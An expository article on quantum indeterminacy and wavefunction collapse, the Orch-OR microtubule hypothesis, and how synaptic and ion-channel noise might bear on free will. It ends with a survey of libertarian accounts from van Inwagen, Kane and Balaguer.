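# Quantum indeterminacy, wavefunction collapse and conscious choice: the Orch-OR microtubule hypothesis and its critics

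## What do indeterminacy and collapse mean, and how could a choice depend on them?

Quantum theories of conscious choice propose that a person's decisions, or the experience of making them, depend on physical events that quantum mechanics does not fix in advance. The idea dates from the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), the original motive was philosophical, because free decisions seemed hard to fit into a world where the past settles everything that follows, and quantum randomness seemed to make them possible. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) still start from the same concern in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, objecting that a purely algorithmic and deterministic brain leaves little room for free will.

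The most detailed proposal is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR, which the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have developed since the mid-1990s. In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) argue that conscious moments are collapses of quantum states inside microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that give cells their shape. Critics dispute the theory's assumptions about the physics of collapse and its claim that delicate quantum states can survive in warm tissue.

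### One molecule, two shapes

The ammonia molecule is a small pyramid, with its nitrogen atom either above or below a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, use it as a simple system with two alternatives, "up" and "down". In quantum mechanics the molecule need not be in one of these shapes. Its wavefunction, the mathematical description from which the theory computes probabilities, can combine both, with a number called an amplitude attached to each. Physicists call such a combination a superposition. Suppose that the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. (Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, but ordinary ones will do here.)

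The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size, which gives 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down. A chemist who prepares 1,000 molecules in this state and checks the shape of each should find roughly 360 up and 640 down. All 1,000 start with the same wavefunction, so it can't be used to predict which molecules will be up and which will be down.

A different measurement can distinguish this superposition from a batch in which 360 of the molecules were up all along and the rest were down. Its two possible results, "plus" and "minus", are equal blends of up and down, with amplitudes of the same sign in plus and opposite signs in minus. For a molecule in the superposition, the probability of plus is half the square of the sum of the molecule's two amplitudes, or (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98. In the mixed batch, each molecule would give plus half the time, so the probability would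 be 0.50. The extra 0.48 is the product of the two amplitudes. This effect is called interference, and experimenters use it to tell a superposition from a mixed batch. Tomaz and colleagues note that it has been reported in molecules of up to 2,000 atoms, when they are carefully isolated from their surroundings.

While nobody measures the molecule, its wavefunction changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is deterministic, which means that the state at one moment fixes the state at every other moment. It is also linear, so a superposition of two starting states evolves into a superposition of the states that those two would each have become, with the same amplitudes.

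Measurement does not fit this pattern. In the textbook account, the wavefunction jumps at random to one alternative when someone measures it, with odds given by the Born rule. This jump is called collapse, or reduction, and a second measurement immediately afterwards finds the same result. But the textbook rules do not define a measurement, and a measuring device is itself made of atoms. If its pointer moves to 1 for an up molecule and to 0 for a down one, linearity leaves molecule and device together in a state with amplitude 0.6 for "up, pointer at 1" and 0.8 for "down, pointer at 0". The equation has removed neither pointer position, yet anyone who looks sees only one, a conflict known as the measurement problem.

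The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* sorts the responses using a dilemma from the physicist John Bell: either the wavefunction leaves something out, or the Schrödinger equation is wrong. Some physicists reject both options and accept the consequences.

### Decoherence, and where it stops

When the ammonia molecule is in air, a passing gas molecule bounces off an up pyramid a little differently from a down one, so after a few collisions the state of the surrounding gas depends slightly on the ammonia molecule's shape. The amplitudes are still 0.6 and 0.8, but each now belongs to a joint state of molecule and gas. The interference term shrinks as the two states of the gas become more distinguishable, a process called decoherence. Once they are fully distinguishable, the term is zero, the chance of "plus" has fallen from 0.98 to 0.50, and no test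 on the ammonia molecule alone can tell it from a member of a mixed batch. The superposition still exists, but it has spread into correlations with so many gas molecules that nobody could track them.

Decoherence is usually very fast. Tomaz and colleagues estimate that it takes about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for ammonia at room temperature and pressure, although electronic superpositions in certain molecules last for hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). How long a superposition could last in a microtubule is one of the main disputes over Orch-OR. Decoherence also helps to explain why people see definite shapes and positions rather than blends like "plus", because interactions with the surroundings leave some states nearly undisturbed and quickly scramble the others.

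Collapse is a further change, as the numbers for the molecule show.

| Stage | Weight of "up" | Weight of "down" | Interference term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated superposition | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| After decoherence | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| After collapse, if the result is up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After collapse, if the result is down | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Decoherence explains the zero in the second row but nothing in the rows below it. The physicist Maximilian Schlosshauer writes in *Quantum Decoherence* (2019) that decoherence cannot by itself solve the measurement problem, since the usual derivation already assumes the Born rule and the collapse postulate. Physicists with otherwise different views agree on this. In *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, McKeever and Nazir (2026) say that decoherence explains why interference disappears and which alternatives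 remain, but leave open why only one of them occurs.

### Is anything really undetermined?

An outcome is indeterminate, in the sense that matters for free will, if no earlier physical fact determines it. Whether the ammonia molecule's result is indeterminate in this sense depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

Collapse theories add random collapses to the Schrödinger equation. Their indeterminacy is real, because nothing earlier fixes the result of a collapse. In the best-known version, by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle collapses to a definite place about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years. A lone molecule will therefore almost never collapse, but a measuring device's pointer contains so many particles that one of them collapses almost at once and settles the position of the whole pointer. The randomness is also hard to remove, because a deterministic collapse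 theory would allow signals faster than light, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quantum theory points out. Penrose's proposal is a collapse theory in which gravity causes the collapse.

Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie first put forward in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, has no indeterminacy. Particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction guides their motion by an exact law. In about 360 of the 1,000 molecules, the particles happened to start in positions that led to up, and the figure of 36 per cent reflects our ignorance of those positions. The simple ignorance account above failed because it left out the guiding wave, which still carries both alternatives and produces the interference. The drawback of Bohmian mechanics is that each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that instant, however distant.

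Experimental tests of Bell's theorem do not prove that nature is indeterministic, though people sometimes take them to. The tests measure correlations between separated particles, and the results exclude theories in which preset values fix the outcomes and no influence travels between distant places. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic but includes such influences, so the results do not exclude it. Tomaz and colleagues describe another possibility, superdeterminism, in which hidden factors correlate the experimenters' choice of settings with the particles they measure. Few physicists support it, partly because experimenters have used light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so any such correlation would have to date from the early universe.

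In Hugh Everett's theory, now known as many-worlds, the Schrödinger equation holds without exception and collapse never happens. The state with two pointer positions literally describes two branches of the world, one with the pointer at 1 and the other with it at 0, and decoherence keeps the branches from interfering. Every outcome occurs, and the branches together evolve deterministically, so it is hard to explain what the number 0.36 is a probability of. McKeever and Nazir report a continuing debate over attempts to explain it. If a decision depended on such an event, the person would decide both ways, in different branches.

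According to the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views that began with Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, measurement outcomes are objectively random. Many of its adherents treat the wavefunction as a tool for prediction and collapse as only an update of what the observer knows. In their view, nature still involves chance, but collapse is not a physical process.

Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, reported in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17 per cent views that treat quantum states purely as information, 15 per cent many-worlds, 7 per cent Bohmian mechanics and 4 per cent spontaneous collapse. Only 24 per cent thought their preferred interpretation was correct, as opposed to adequate or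 useful. Any theory of choice built on quantum chance therefore starts from a contested premise, and Orch-OR starts from one of the less popular ones, although a poll can't establish which interpretation is right. Collapse theories have the advantage of being testable, because they predict small departures from standard quantum mechanics.

### How a neuron fires

A physical event can presumably affect a decision only by affecting neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, most of them on its branching dendrites and its cell body. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap, binds to receptors on the receiving cell and opens channels for charged particles. Some inputs push the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane towards the level at which the cell fires (excitation), and others push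 it away from that level (inhibition).

The cell in effect adds these contributions up. Hameroff and Penrose summarise the standard model, which goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. In this model, a neuron fires if the combined voltage at the start of its axon, the output fibre, reaches a threshold. The spike is all-or-none, so an input far above the threshold produces no bigger a spike than one that just reaches it. A tiny difference in input can therefore determine whether a neuron fires, but only if the neuron is already close to the threshold. The spike travels along the axon to the next synapses, where it triggers the release of transmitter only some of the time.

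The unpredictability in that last detail does not by itself show that quantum chance is involved. Heat makes molecules jostle, and the outcome can be random in practice even when the molecules' earlier positions and velocities determine it. Neuroscientists also associate a thought or perception with the joint activity of thousands of connected neurons, not with a single spike.

### Three claims that often run together

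Libertarianism about free will (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that people have free will and that it requires some choices to be undetermined. Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Of these two views, only libertarianism requires a source of indeterminacy, which quantum mechanics might provide.

**Quantum chance influences choices.** This is the most modest of the claims, and it gives consciousness no special place in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* name the philosopher Robert Kane as someone who invokes undetermined quantum events in an account of free will. A defender has to show that the indeterminacy is real, which Bohmians and Everettians deny. They must also show that undetermined events can change which neurons fire, and through them a decision, instead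 of averaging out across thousands of cells. Finally, they need a reason, which no experiment could supply, to think that a choice that depended on such an event was the person's own doing and not an accident. The claim does not require long-lived superpositions in the brain, because if outcomes are random at all, they are random after decoherence too.

**The mind causes or steers collapse.** In the 1960s the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that the observer's consciousness changes the state of the measured system. If the mind only causes collapse, it ensures that the molecule ends up either up or down, but the odds stay at 36 to 64 and the person has no control over the result. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed a form of control, in which an intention briefly raises the probability that a synapse releases its transmitter. According to the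 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consciousness, they gave no further justification for this assumption. If an intention similarly raised the ammonia molecule's chance of up to one half, 1,000 trials would yield about 500 ups, where the Born rule gives 360. An effect of that size would be easy to see, and it would mean that standard quantum mechanics fails where minds are involved. The physicist Henry Stapp has proposed instead that attention prolongs a pattern of brain activity through repeated collapses. Defending any view of this kind requires establishing that collapse is a physical event and that it responds to minds. None of the mainstream interpretations gives conscious observers such a role.

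**Orch-OR claims that a physical collapse is itself the conscious event**, so collapse explains consciousness rather than the reverse. Hameroff and Penrose propose that collapse happens everywhere in nature without needing an observer, each time with a minute element of "proto-consciousness". In their theory, full consciousness arises where biology has organised the collapses and coupled them to the activity of neurons. They therefore have to show that collapse is a real physical process, which would rule out the interpretations of Bohm and Everett and the view that collapse is a change in knowledge. They also have to show that microtubules can hold a superposition, shielded from the surroundings, until it collapses in the way the theory describes, and that the result affects whether neurons fire. Finally, they have to explain why a collapse should feel like anything.

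Even if all of that held, it would yield conscious moments but not yet conscious choices. Tomaz and colleagues describe Orch-OR as tracing consciousness to the random character of collapse, but Penrose is looking for something other than randomness, since an ordinary computer can run a random process. He starts from the claim that conscious understanding is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it, however much time and memory it had. So the selection of one alternative over another would have to follow something that is neither an algorithm nor chance. Hameroff and Penrose accept that in an uncontrolled setting the environment would add a random element to each result and completely mask any such influence. Their theory thus needs isolation from the surroundings both to keep the superposition going until it collapses and to keep noise from deciding the outcome.

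## Can a quantum event change whether a neuron fires?

In dim light, a single photon can trigger an electrical response in a rod cell of the retina, and quantum theory gives only the probability that the cell will absorb it. Quantum events outside the brain can therefore affect neurons. They can also affect behavior, as they would if someone decided to raise an arm whenever a Geiger counter clicked. It is harder to show that undetermined events inside the brain also affect neurons, and that the effects are large enough to alter decisions.

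### From one molecule to a decision

The smallest event likely to matter is the opening of an ion channel, a protein pore in the cell membrane. Channels open and close at random, with probabilities that depend on the voltage. In a recording reproduced in *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses*, a single open channel passed about 41 million ions per second, so a one-millisecond opening would let through about 41,000. A change in the shape of one protein thus produces a measurable electrical signal.

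How much the random opening of ion channels affects a neuron's signals depends largely on the width of its axon. The squid giant axon, up to a millimetre across, has so many channels that their randomness averages out. In an axon less than 0.3 micrometres wide, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a spike with no input. These spurious spikes become exponentially more common as axons get thinner, and below about 0.1 micrometres they would make an axon useless for communication. The thinnest axons in animals are about that wide, which suggests that channel noise limited how thin axons could evolve to be. The axons that link nearby cells in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres wide. Channel noise in these axons mostly shifts the timing of spikes, by up to a millisecond or so, and seldom stops one.

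Synapses add more noise. They store transmitter in vesicles, membrane bubbles that each hold about 2,000 molecules. A spike that reaches a cortical synapse often releases no transmitter. *The causal consciousness* cites measured release probabilities of 0.16 to 0.30 per spike, while *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (Georgiev, 2021) uses 0.35 for the cortex and treats release in sensory and motor pathways as reliable. Even when a vesicle opens, the receiving cell's response typically varies by more than a fifth of its average size.

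Suppose a neuron has 100 active synapses, each with a release probability of 0.35, and fires if at least 35 of them release. A given synapse determines whether the neuron fires only if exactly 34 of the other 99 release, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 50, that synapse would determine the outcome about once in 1,000 trials. Real neurons have thousands of synapses of unequal strength, but a single molecular event can still change whether they fire only when they are near the threshold.

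It is harder for a single spike to change a decision, because the brain averages many signals. When a neuron adds up N inputs with independent noise, the signal grows in proportion to N but the noise only in proportion to √N. If the noise in each of 10,000 inputs is as large as the signal, the noise in the total is only 1 per cent of the total signal. Recordings from monkeys indicate that the brain also averages evidence over time as it forms a decision. Averaging works less well where neurons share the same noise, as they do in networks with feedback, and a few spikes might tip a network that is evenly balanced between two stable patterns. It is unclear how often human decisions are so finely balanced. Some neuroscientists attribute most of the variability in complex behaviour to the brain's imperfect methods of inference, and a smaller part to noise in neurons.

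*Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* describes another possible route, through the electric fields that active neurons create in the fluid around them. There is good evidence that these fields influence the firing of nearby cells. The idea that quantum events at ion channels could affect many neurons through these fields is a hypothesis. One difficulty is that a single channel contributes very little to a field that thousands of cells generate together.

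### Beck and Eccles's tunnelling trigger

In their 1992 model, Beck and Eccles located quantum chance at the step where a spike triggers the release of a vesicle. An energy barrier holds the vesicle back. Heat can supply enough energy to get over such a barrier, but a quantum particle can also pass through one that it lacks the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling. The particle in their model is a quasi-particle, a collective motion that behaves mathematically like a single particle. The standard approximation for the rate of tunnelling is

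k = ω₀ exp[−(2/ħ) ∫ √(2M(V(q) − E)) dq]

Here ω₀ is the number of attempts per second, M the effective mass of the quasi-particle, E its energy, V(q) the height of the barrier at position q, and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. The integral covers the positions where V(q) is greater than E.

The chance of tunnelling falls steeply as the particle's mass increases, because the mass appears in the exponent. If a barrier is 1 nanometre wide and rises 0.05 electronvolts above the particle's energy, about twice the typical thermal energy at body temperature, an electron gets through on roughly one attempt in 10. A particle ten times as heavy gets through on one in 1,400, and a hydrogen nucleus on about one in 10⁴³.

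According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beck and Eccles calculated that quantum processes can be distinguished from thermal ones at energies above about 0.01 electronvolts, and that an effective mass below ten electron masses is enough to ensure this at a site several nanometres across. A rough check agrees. A particle of mass M confined to a length L has an energy of about (2πħ/L)²/2M, or 0.017 electronvolts for ten electron masses and 3 nanometres. A hydrogen nucleus would have only about 0.0001 electronvolts, so thermal motion would swamp its quantum effects. The tunnelling takes at most about 10⁻¹² seconds, while cellular processes take 10⁻⁹ seconds or longer, so the model needs no long-lived superposition.

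Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, proposed that the tunnelling particle is an electron that moves between molecules in the synaptic membrane. Later versions, including Glazebrook and Georgiev's (2018) in *The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex*, focus on the SNARE proteins, which zip together when calcium arrives and pull the vesicle into the membrane. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) suggests that the tunnelling particle is a Davydov soliton, a packet of vibrational energy that travels along a protein without spreading out. A light particle or excitation has to do the tunnelling, because a whole SNARE protein is millions of times heavier than the limit.

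The model has little support. It gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, a range that includes the measured values but would also include most other possible results. Varying the temperature would be a sharper test. *The causal consciousness* notes that the rate of thermal crossing depends strongly on temperature, whereas the rate of pure tunnelling does not. But experimenters would have to isolate the trigger, because cooling a synapse also slows its calcium channels and fusion machinery.

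Even if the tunnelling were real, independent random events at separate synapses would most plausibly produce a random network rather than the coordinated activity associated with thought, as the physicist Klaus Hepp argued. Beck suggested that noise might strengthen weak signals and help create order, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as unsolved. The physicist Matthew Fisher has since proposed that entangled nuclear spins in calcium phosphate clusters could coordinate release across neurons, but this would require quantum coherence that lasts for hours. The tunnelling does not depend on Eccles's separate idea that an intention raises the probability of release.

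### Do calcium ions spread out like waves?

Henry Stapp has argued that quantum mechanics enters at the synapse even without tunnelling. Calcium ions enter the nerve terminal through a channel less than a nanometre wide, then drift to the sites that trigger release. Because the channel is so narrow, the uncertainty principle makes each ion's sideways velocity uncertain. Stapp infers that the ion's wavefunction spreads until it is much larger than the trigger site, so the quantum state includes both the ion's arrival and its failure to arrive. In a passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse*, he insists that one must retain both possibilities. In *Nerve Terminals and the Need to Use Quantum Theory*, Stapp (2011) concludes that the claim of classical determinism in living brains is "empirically indefensible".

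Confining an ion to a channel of width Δx makes its velocity uncertain by about ħ/mΔx, where m is the ion's mass. For a calcium ion in a channel 1 nanometre wide, this is about 1.6 metres per second. At body temperature, the ion's thermal velocity in any one direction is typically about 250 metres per second, or roughly 160 times as large. Thermal motion therefore affects where the ion goes far more than the quantum uncertainty caused by confinement.

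The ion's wavefunction also has no time to spread freely, because inside a cell the ion collides with water molecules almost immediately. In empty space, a velocity uncertainty of 1.6 metres per second would spread the ion's position over 1.6 micrometres in a microsecond. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) notes that one collision destroys any superposition of positions further apart than the wavelength of the particle that hits the ion, which for a water molecule at body temperature is about 0.03 nanometres.

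Yet the same number partly supports Stapp's conclusion. An ion confined to 0.03 nanometres has an uncertainty in velocity of about 50 metres per second, a fifth of its thermal velocity. The collisions would thus be a much larger source of quantum uncertainty than the channel, and each one makes the next less predictable. Quantum events could therefore plausibly affect whether a given calcium ion reaches its target, though not for the reason Stapp gives. Neurotransmitter release also depends on several calcium ions, so one ion's path matters only if the others that arrive are just short of the number needed.

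### Amplification by chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a difference grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time τ, it becomes a billion times larger in about 21τ. In a brain circuit with a τ of 10 milliseconds, this growth would take about a fifth of a second.

Wiseman and Eisert (2007), in *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, use this reasoning to argue that no technology could predict a person's behaviour far in advance. Quantum mechanics rules out exact knowledge of both the position and the momentum of every particle in the brain, and chaos would enlarge the remaining uncertainty until it affected visible behaviour. They compare the brain to Saturn's moon Hyperion, whose orientation would become completely unpredictable in only 20 years because of quantum uncertainty. They expect a brain to become unpredictable far sooner,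 although they do not calculate how soon. Both physicists make this argument despite being otherwise sceptical of quantum theories of the brain.

This argument concerns prediction, however, and an unpredictable event can still be determined, as Georgiev points out for classical chaos. Wiseman and Eisert extend the point to quantum mechanics, noting that under the Bohmian interpretation the brain would be deterministic but still unpredictable in principle. Chaos can amplify existing indeterminacy but can't create it.

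Chaos would also amplify a slight change in temperature or blood pressure as readily as the deflection of one ion, so a decision that depended on a quantum event would depend in the same way on countless other small disturbances. This amplification stops wherever a circuit settles into the same pattern from many different starting points. Brain circuits must often do this, because people can reliably recognise a face and give the same answer twice.

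### Is the noise itself quantum?

Everything in the brain is quantum in the sense that it is made of atoms, which obey quantum mechanics. Adams and Petruccione (2019), in *Quantum effects in the brain*, call quantum effects of this kind trivial, in contrast to coherence, entanglement and tunnelling that help a biological process to work. Wiseman and Eisert propose a more practical test, by which a quantum effect is non-trivial if it would convince a biologist to take an advanced course in quantum mechanics.

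By either standard, the known noise in neurons is trivial. Biophysicists model it with ordinary probabilities and no quantum interference term, because thermal randomness is enough to explain it. In many synapses, the random behaviour of channels, vesicles and diffusing molecules can account for all the variation between trials.

Georgiev gives the opposite answer. On this account, the brain's surroundings continually measure its molecules, and each release or failure is one outcome of a quantum measurement. Georgiev then calculates the information in an outcome with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65:

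−0.35 log₂ 0.35 − 0.65 log₂ 0.65 = 0.934 bits

For the whole cortex, with more than 100 trillion synapses, this comes to over 96 terabytes per second, which Georgiev calls an amount of free will. But a biased coin that lands heads 35 per cent of the time also yields 0.934 bits per toss. The formula measures how evenly the probability is divided, and it would give the same number if the randomness came entirely from not knowing how the molecules move. The calculation assumes that the probabilities are quantum, and it does not show whether such randomness would make anyone freer.

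The two answers are more compatible than they seem. Classical models can reproduce every known feature of neural noise, so neuroscientists do not need quantum theory to model it. But the molecular motion that causes the noise involves quantum events at every level, and if those events are undetermined, some spikes probably are too. Measurements of release rates or spike times cannot settle whether spikes are undetermined, because deterministic interpretations such as Bohm's predict the same statistics.

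Some researchers look for stronger effects in the channels themselves. *Human Creativity and Consciousness* describes calculations by Johann Summhammer and colleagues in which a potassium ion's wavefunction spreads out inside the narrowest part of its channel. The front of the wave alters the electrical barriers and so helps the rest to pass, all within about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). If this is right, quantum mechanics plays a non-trivial part in how channels conduct. However, the calculation assumes that the ion's wavelength is comparable to the spacing of the barriers, which is roughly 0.3 nanometres, and Tegmark's formula gives a wavelength of only about 0.02 nanometres for potassium. The recent review *Quantum biology* presents tunnelling in ion channels and transmitter release as better supported than Orch-OR, but says only that channels "may exploit" it.

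### Randomness without quantum computation

The lecture slides *Quantum neurophysiology* list two main criticisms of quantum theories of the brain: that quantum fluctuations average out in anything as large as a neuron, and that a warm, noisy environment destroys coherent states. Averaging is a problem for any theory in which chance events influence choices, but decoherence is a problem only for theories that need a lasting superposition.

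A quantum computer uses interference between many alternatives to make some answers more likely than others, so it must keep those alternatives coherent until the calculation ends. Wiseman and Eisert stress that if each part of a system is coherent internally but not with the rest, the whole is no more powerful than an ordinary computer. Quantum error correction can extend a computation, but only if each basic operation fails less than about once in 1,000 times, an error rate they consider implausibly low for the brain. Gassab and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether the brain acts as a quantum computer.

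*Naturalizing perceptual experience* proposes that cortical neurons compute with quantum information, and states that this requires ions at the membrane to stay coherent for more than 0.4 milliseconds. Tegmark estimates that a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, which involves about a million ions, stays coherent for 10⁻²⁰ seconds. That corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for a single ion, which is some 40 billion times too short.

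## Would a choice that depended on chance be free?

If undetermined events in the brain sometimes tip a decision, libertarians about free will would welcome the news, because they think a decision fixed by earlier events could not be free. But people do not control what happens by chance, so it is unclear how chance could give them control over their decisions. Measuring neurons cannot settle this question, because the answer depends on what freedom requires.

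### Why determinism looks like a threat

The best-known case for the libertarian requirement is the consequence argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no say over either, so we seem to have no say over our acts. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen made this precise in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), with the example of a judge who can spare a criminal's life by raising his right hand at a certain time. The judge is not drugged, paralysed or under pressure. After calm deliberation he keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies.

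Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, P a complete description at the moment when he keeps his hand down, and L all the laws of physics. Determinism means that a complete description of the world at any one moment, together with L, implies the description at every other moment. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together imply P.
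2. If the judge had raised his hand, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L together imply P, he could have made "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have made "P₀ and L" false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

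Step 5 relies on P₀ being about a time before the judge was born. As a comparison, van Inwagen takes the statement that the Armada was defeated in 1588 and he will never go to Alaska. He can make this statement false only by going to Alaska. For step 6, he imagines a physicist who can build a machine that sends protons faster than light. Even if the physicist never builds it, "nothing travels faster than light" would not be a law, because nobody can make a law false.

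A later version, by van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, treats a fact as untouchable if nobody could ever have done anything about it. It relies on the principle that if p is untouchable, and so is "if p, then q", then q is untouchable too. *How to Make Beta Better* describes how van Inwagen had to revise an earlier form of this principle after Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. In their example, someone could have tossed a coin but didn't. They could not have ensured that it landed heads, or that it landed tails, but they could have ensured that it landed one way or the other. Van Inwagen now counts a fact as untouchable only if nobody could have changed it whatever their knowledge or luck. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because a lucky toss would have produced heads. The distant past is still untouchable, because no amount of luck would let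 anyone change it.

### One decision, a thousand times

Van Inwagen thinks indeterminism also poses a problem for free will. In his example, Jane is deciding whether to confess a lie, and an electrical pulse in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left, she will confess, and if it goes right, she will stay silent. Nothing determines which way it will go. It is hard to see how the outcome could be up to Jane, because if she did something to make the pulse go left, its path would be determined.

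Van Inwagen sharpened the objection in 2000, in a passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes. Alice must decide whether to lie. God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her decision and lets it run again. After about a thousand replays, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen argues that anyone watching would conclude that the next result was a matter of chance, and that the original decision was too, since it was no different from the replays. In a later version, the decision goes one way in 30 per cent of replays and the other in 70 per cent.

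Suppose, then, that Alice tells the truth in 700 of 1,000 replays. Her character and reasons could explain why she tells the truth that often, since a more honest person might have done so in 900. But her character, reasons and effort are the same in every replay up to the moment of choice, so they can't explain why she tells the truth in one replay and lies in the next. If we praised her for the truth and blamed her for the lie, we would be responding to a difference that nothing about her had produced.

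The weak point in this argument is the word "chance". Van Woudenberg (2020), in *On Freedom's Mystery*, separates four meanings: that an event is unpredictable, that it lacks a determining cause, that no agent controls it, or that no agent intended it. He concludes that the argument fails on all four. The replays show that Alice's choice lacked a determining cause, which libertarians already held. They deny that this means she lacked control, and the replays alone can't prove them wrong.

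Libertarians must still explain how a person controls an undetermined choice. If Alice carried a device that randomly made her tell the truth with a probability of 0.7 and lie with a probability of 0.3, nobody would call the result her free choice. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes like these. Libertarians respond by trying to identify a difference.

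### Trying to do two things at once

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, holds that free will requires people to be the ultimate originators of at least some of their own purposes. If a woman's character makes her help a stranger, she does so of her own free will only if she is partly responsible for that character, through earlier choices that helped to form it. Those choices came from an earlier character, and so on back to childhood. The regress can stop only at choices that nothing had already settled, which Kane calls self-forming actions. They can be rare, because a person can also be responsible for acts that follow inevitably from a character they helped to form. Van Inwagen, in *Thinking about Free Will*, makes a similar point with the example of a corrupt politician who can no longer refuse a bribe but who once chose freely to start taking them.

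In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane proposes that she tries to do both at once, and that the conflict between the two efforts creates noise in her brain, which leaves the outcome undetermined. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own.

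Kane compares cases in which chance could have spoiled an action. In one, an undetermined event in a nerve might have made an assassin's arm twitch, but the shot hits its target. The assassin is still responsible for the death because the effort succeeded despite the chance of failure. Bob Doyle, in Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane’s Libertarianism*, adds that the businesswoman can take responsibility for either choice because she has excellent reasons for both.

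This is a good answer to the objection that an undetermined choice is an accident, since people are not usually trying to bring accidents about. It also distinguishes the businesswoman from Alice, whose device did not complete anything she was trying to do. But the businesswoman makes two efforts that cannot both succeed, whereas the assassin made only one. If she stops to help in 700 of 1,000 replays, she makes both efforts in the other 300 too. Kane's account can explain why she is responsible for helping when she helps, but not what she did to make that effort succeed. It is also odd to suppose that people in a dilemma try to make both choices when they know that the two are incompatible.

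### A choice that nothing else settled

Balaguer's account in *Libertarianism* (2023) does not require a double effort. In his example, Ralph is ordering dessert and feels completely torn between chocolate and apple pie. He has reasons for each, does not believe that either is better, and picks chocolate without resolving the conflict. Balaguer calls this a torn decision. Such a decision is wholly undetermined if the two options are about equally likely at the moment of choice and nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thought significantly influences which he picks.

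In that case, Balaguer argues, Ralph made the choice and nothing made him do it, and that is enough to make the choice his. Indeterminacy rules out things that would have destroyed his control, such as an unconscious compulsion to pick chocolate, but it does not create that control. A critic might object that quantum events, not Ralph, settled the choice. Balaguer accepts that quantum events settled it, but replies that a decision is an event in the brain and that these quantum events are parts of it. If they had come before the decision and fixed it, the choice would not have been Ralph's.

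On Balaguer's view, if Ralph felt evenly torn but picked chocolate in 700 of 1,000 replays, something outside his conscious reasons would be making chocolate more likely, and his choice would be at most partly free.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom objects that the agent disappears from this account. Ralph's reasons leave both options open, and nothing else about him produces one choice rather than the other. Balaguer replies that control need not involve causing the outcome in this way, and that the kind Ralph has is still worth wanting. This reply is only partly convincing. If choosing chocolate is the event that settles the matter, then saying that the choice settled it is close to a truism. Balaguer has shown that nobody and nothing else chose for Ralph, which is a real form of independence, but he has not answered Pereboom's question about what Ralph contributed to the outcome.

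Balaguer thinks there are no good arguments that human beings have this freedom. We can't learn whether subatomic events are undetermined from a feeling of being free or from the conviction that people deserve praise and blame.

### Chance first, choice afterwards

Two-stage models put chance earlier in the process, where it can supply options without making the final selection. William James is usually credited with the first, in his 1884 lecture "The Dilemma of Determinism". James imagined choosing between two streets for his walk home, then having the universe wind back ten minutes so that he could take the other, and argued that both walks would look equally rational afterwards. In Daniel Dennett's 1978 version, an undetermined process brings considerations to mind, and the person then evaluates them and reaches a decision. Alfred Mele developed a related model in 1995, and Doyle defends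 one in which random events generate possibilities and a nearly deterministic will selects among them.

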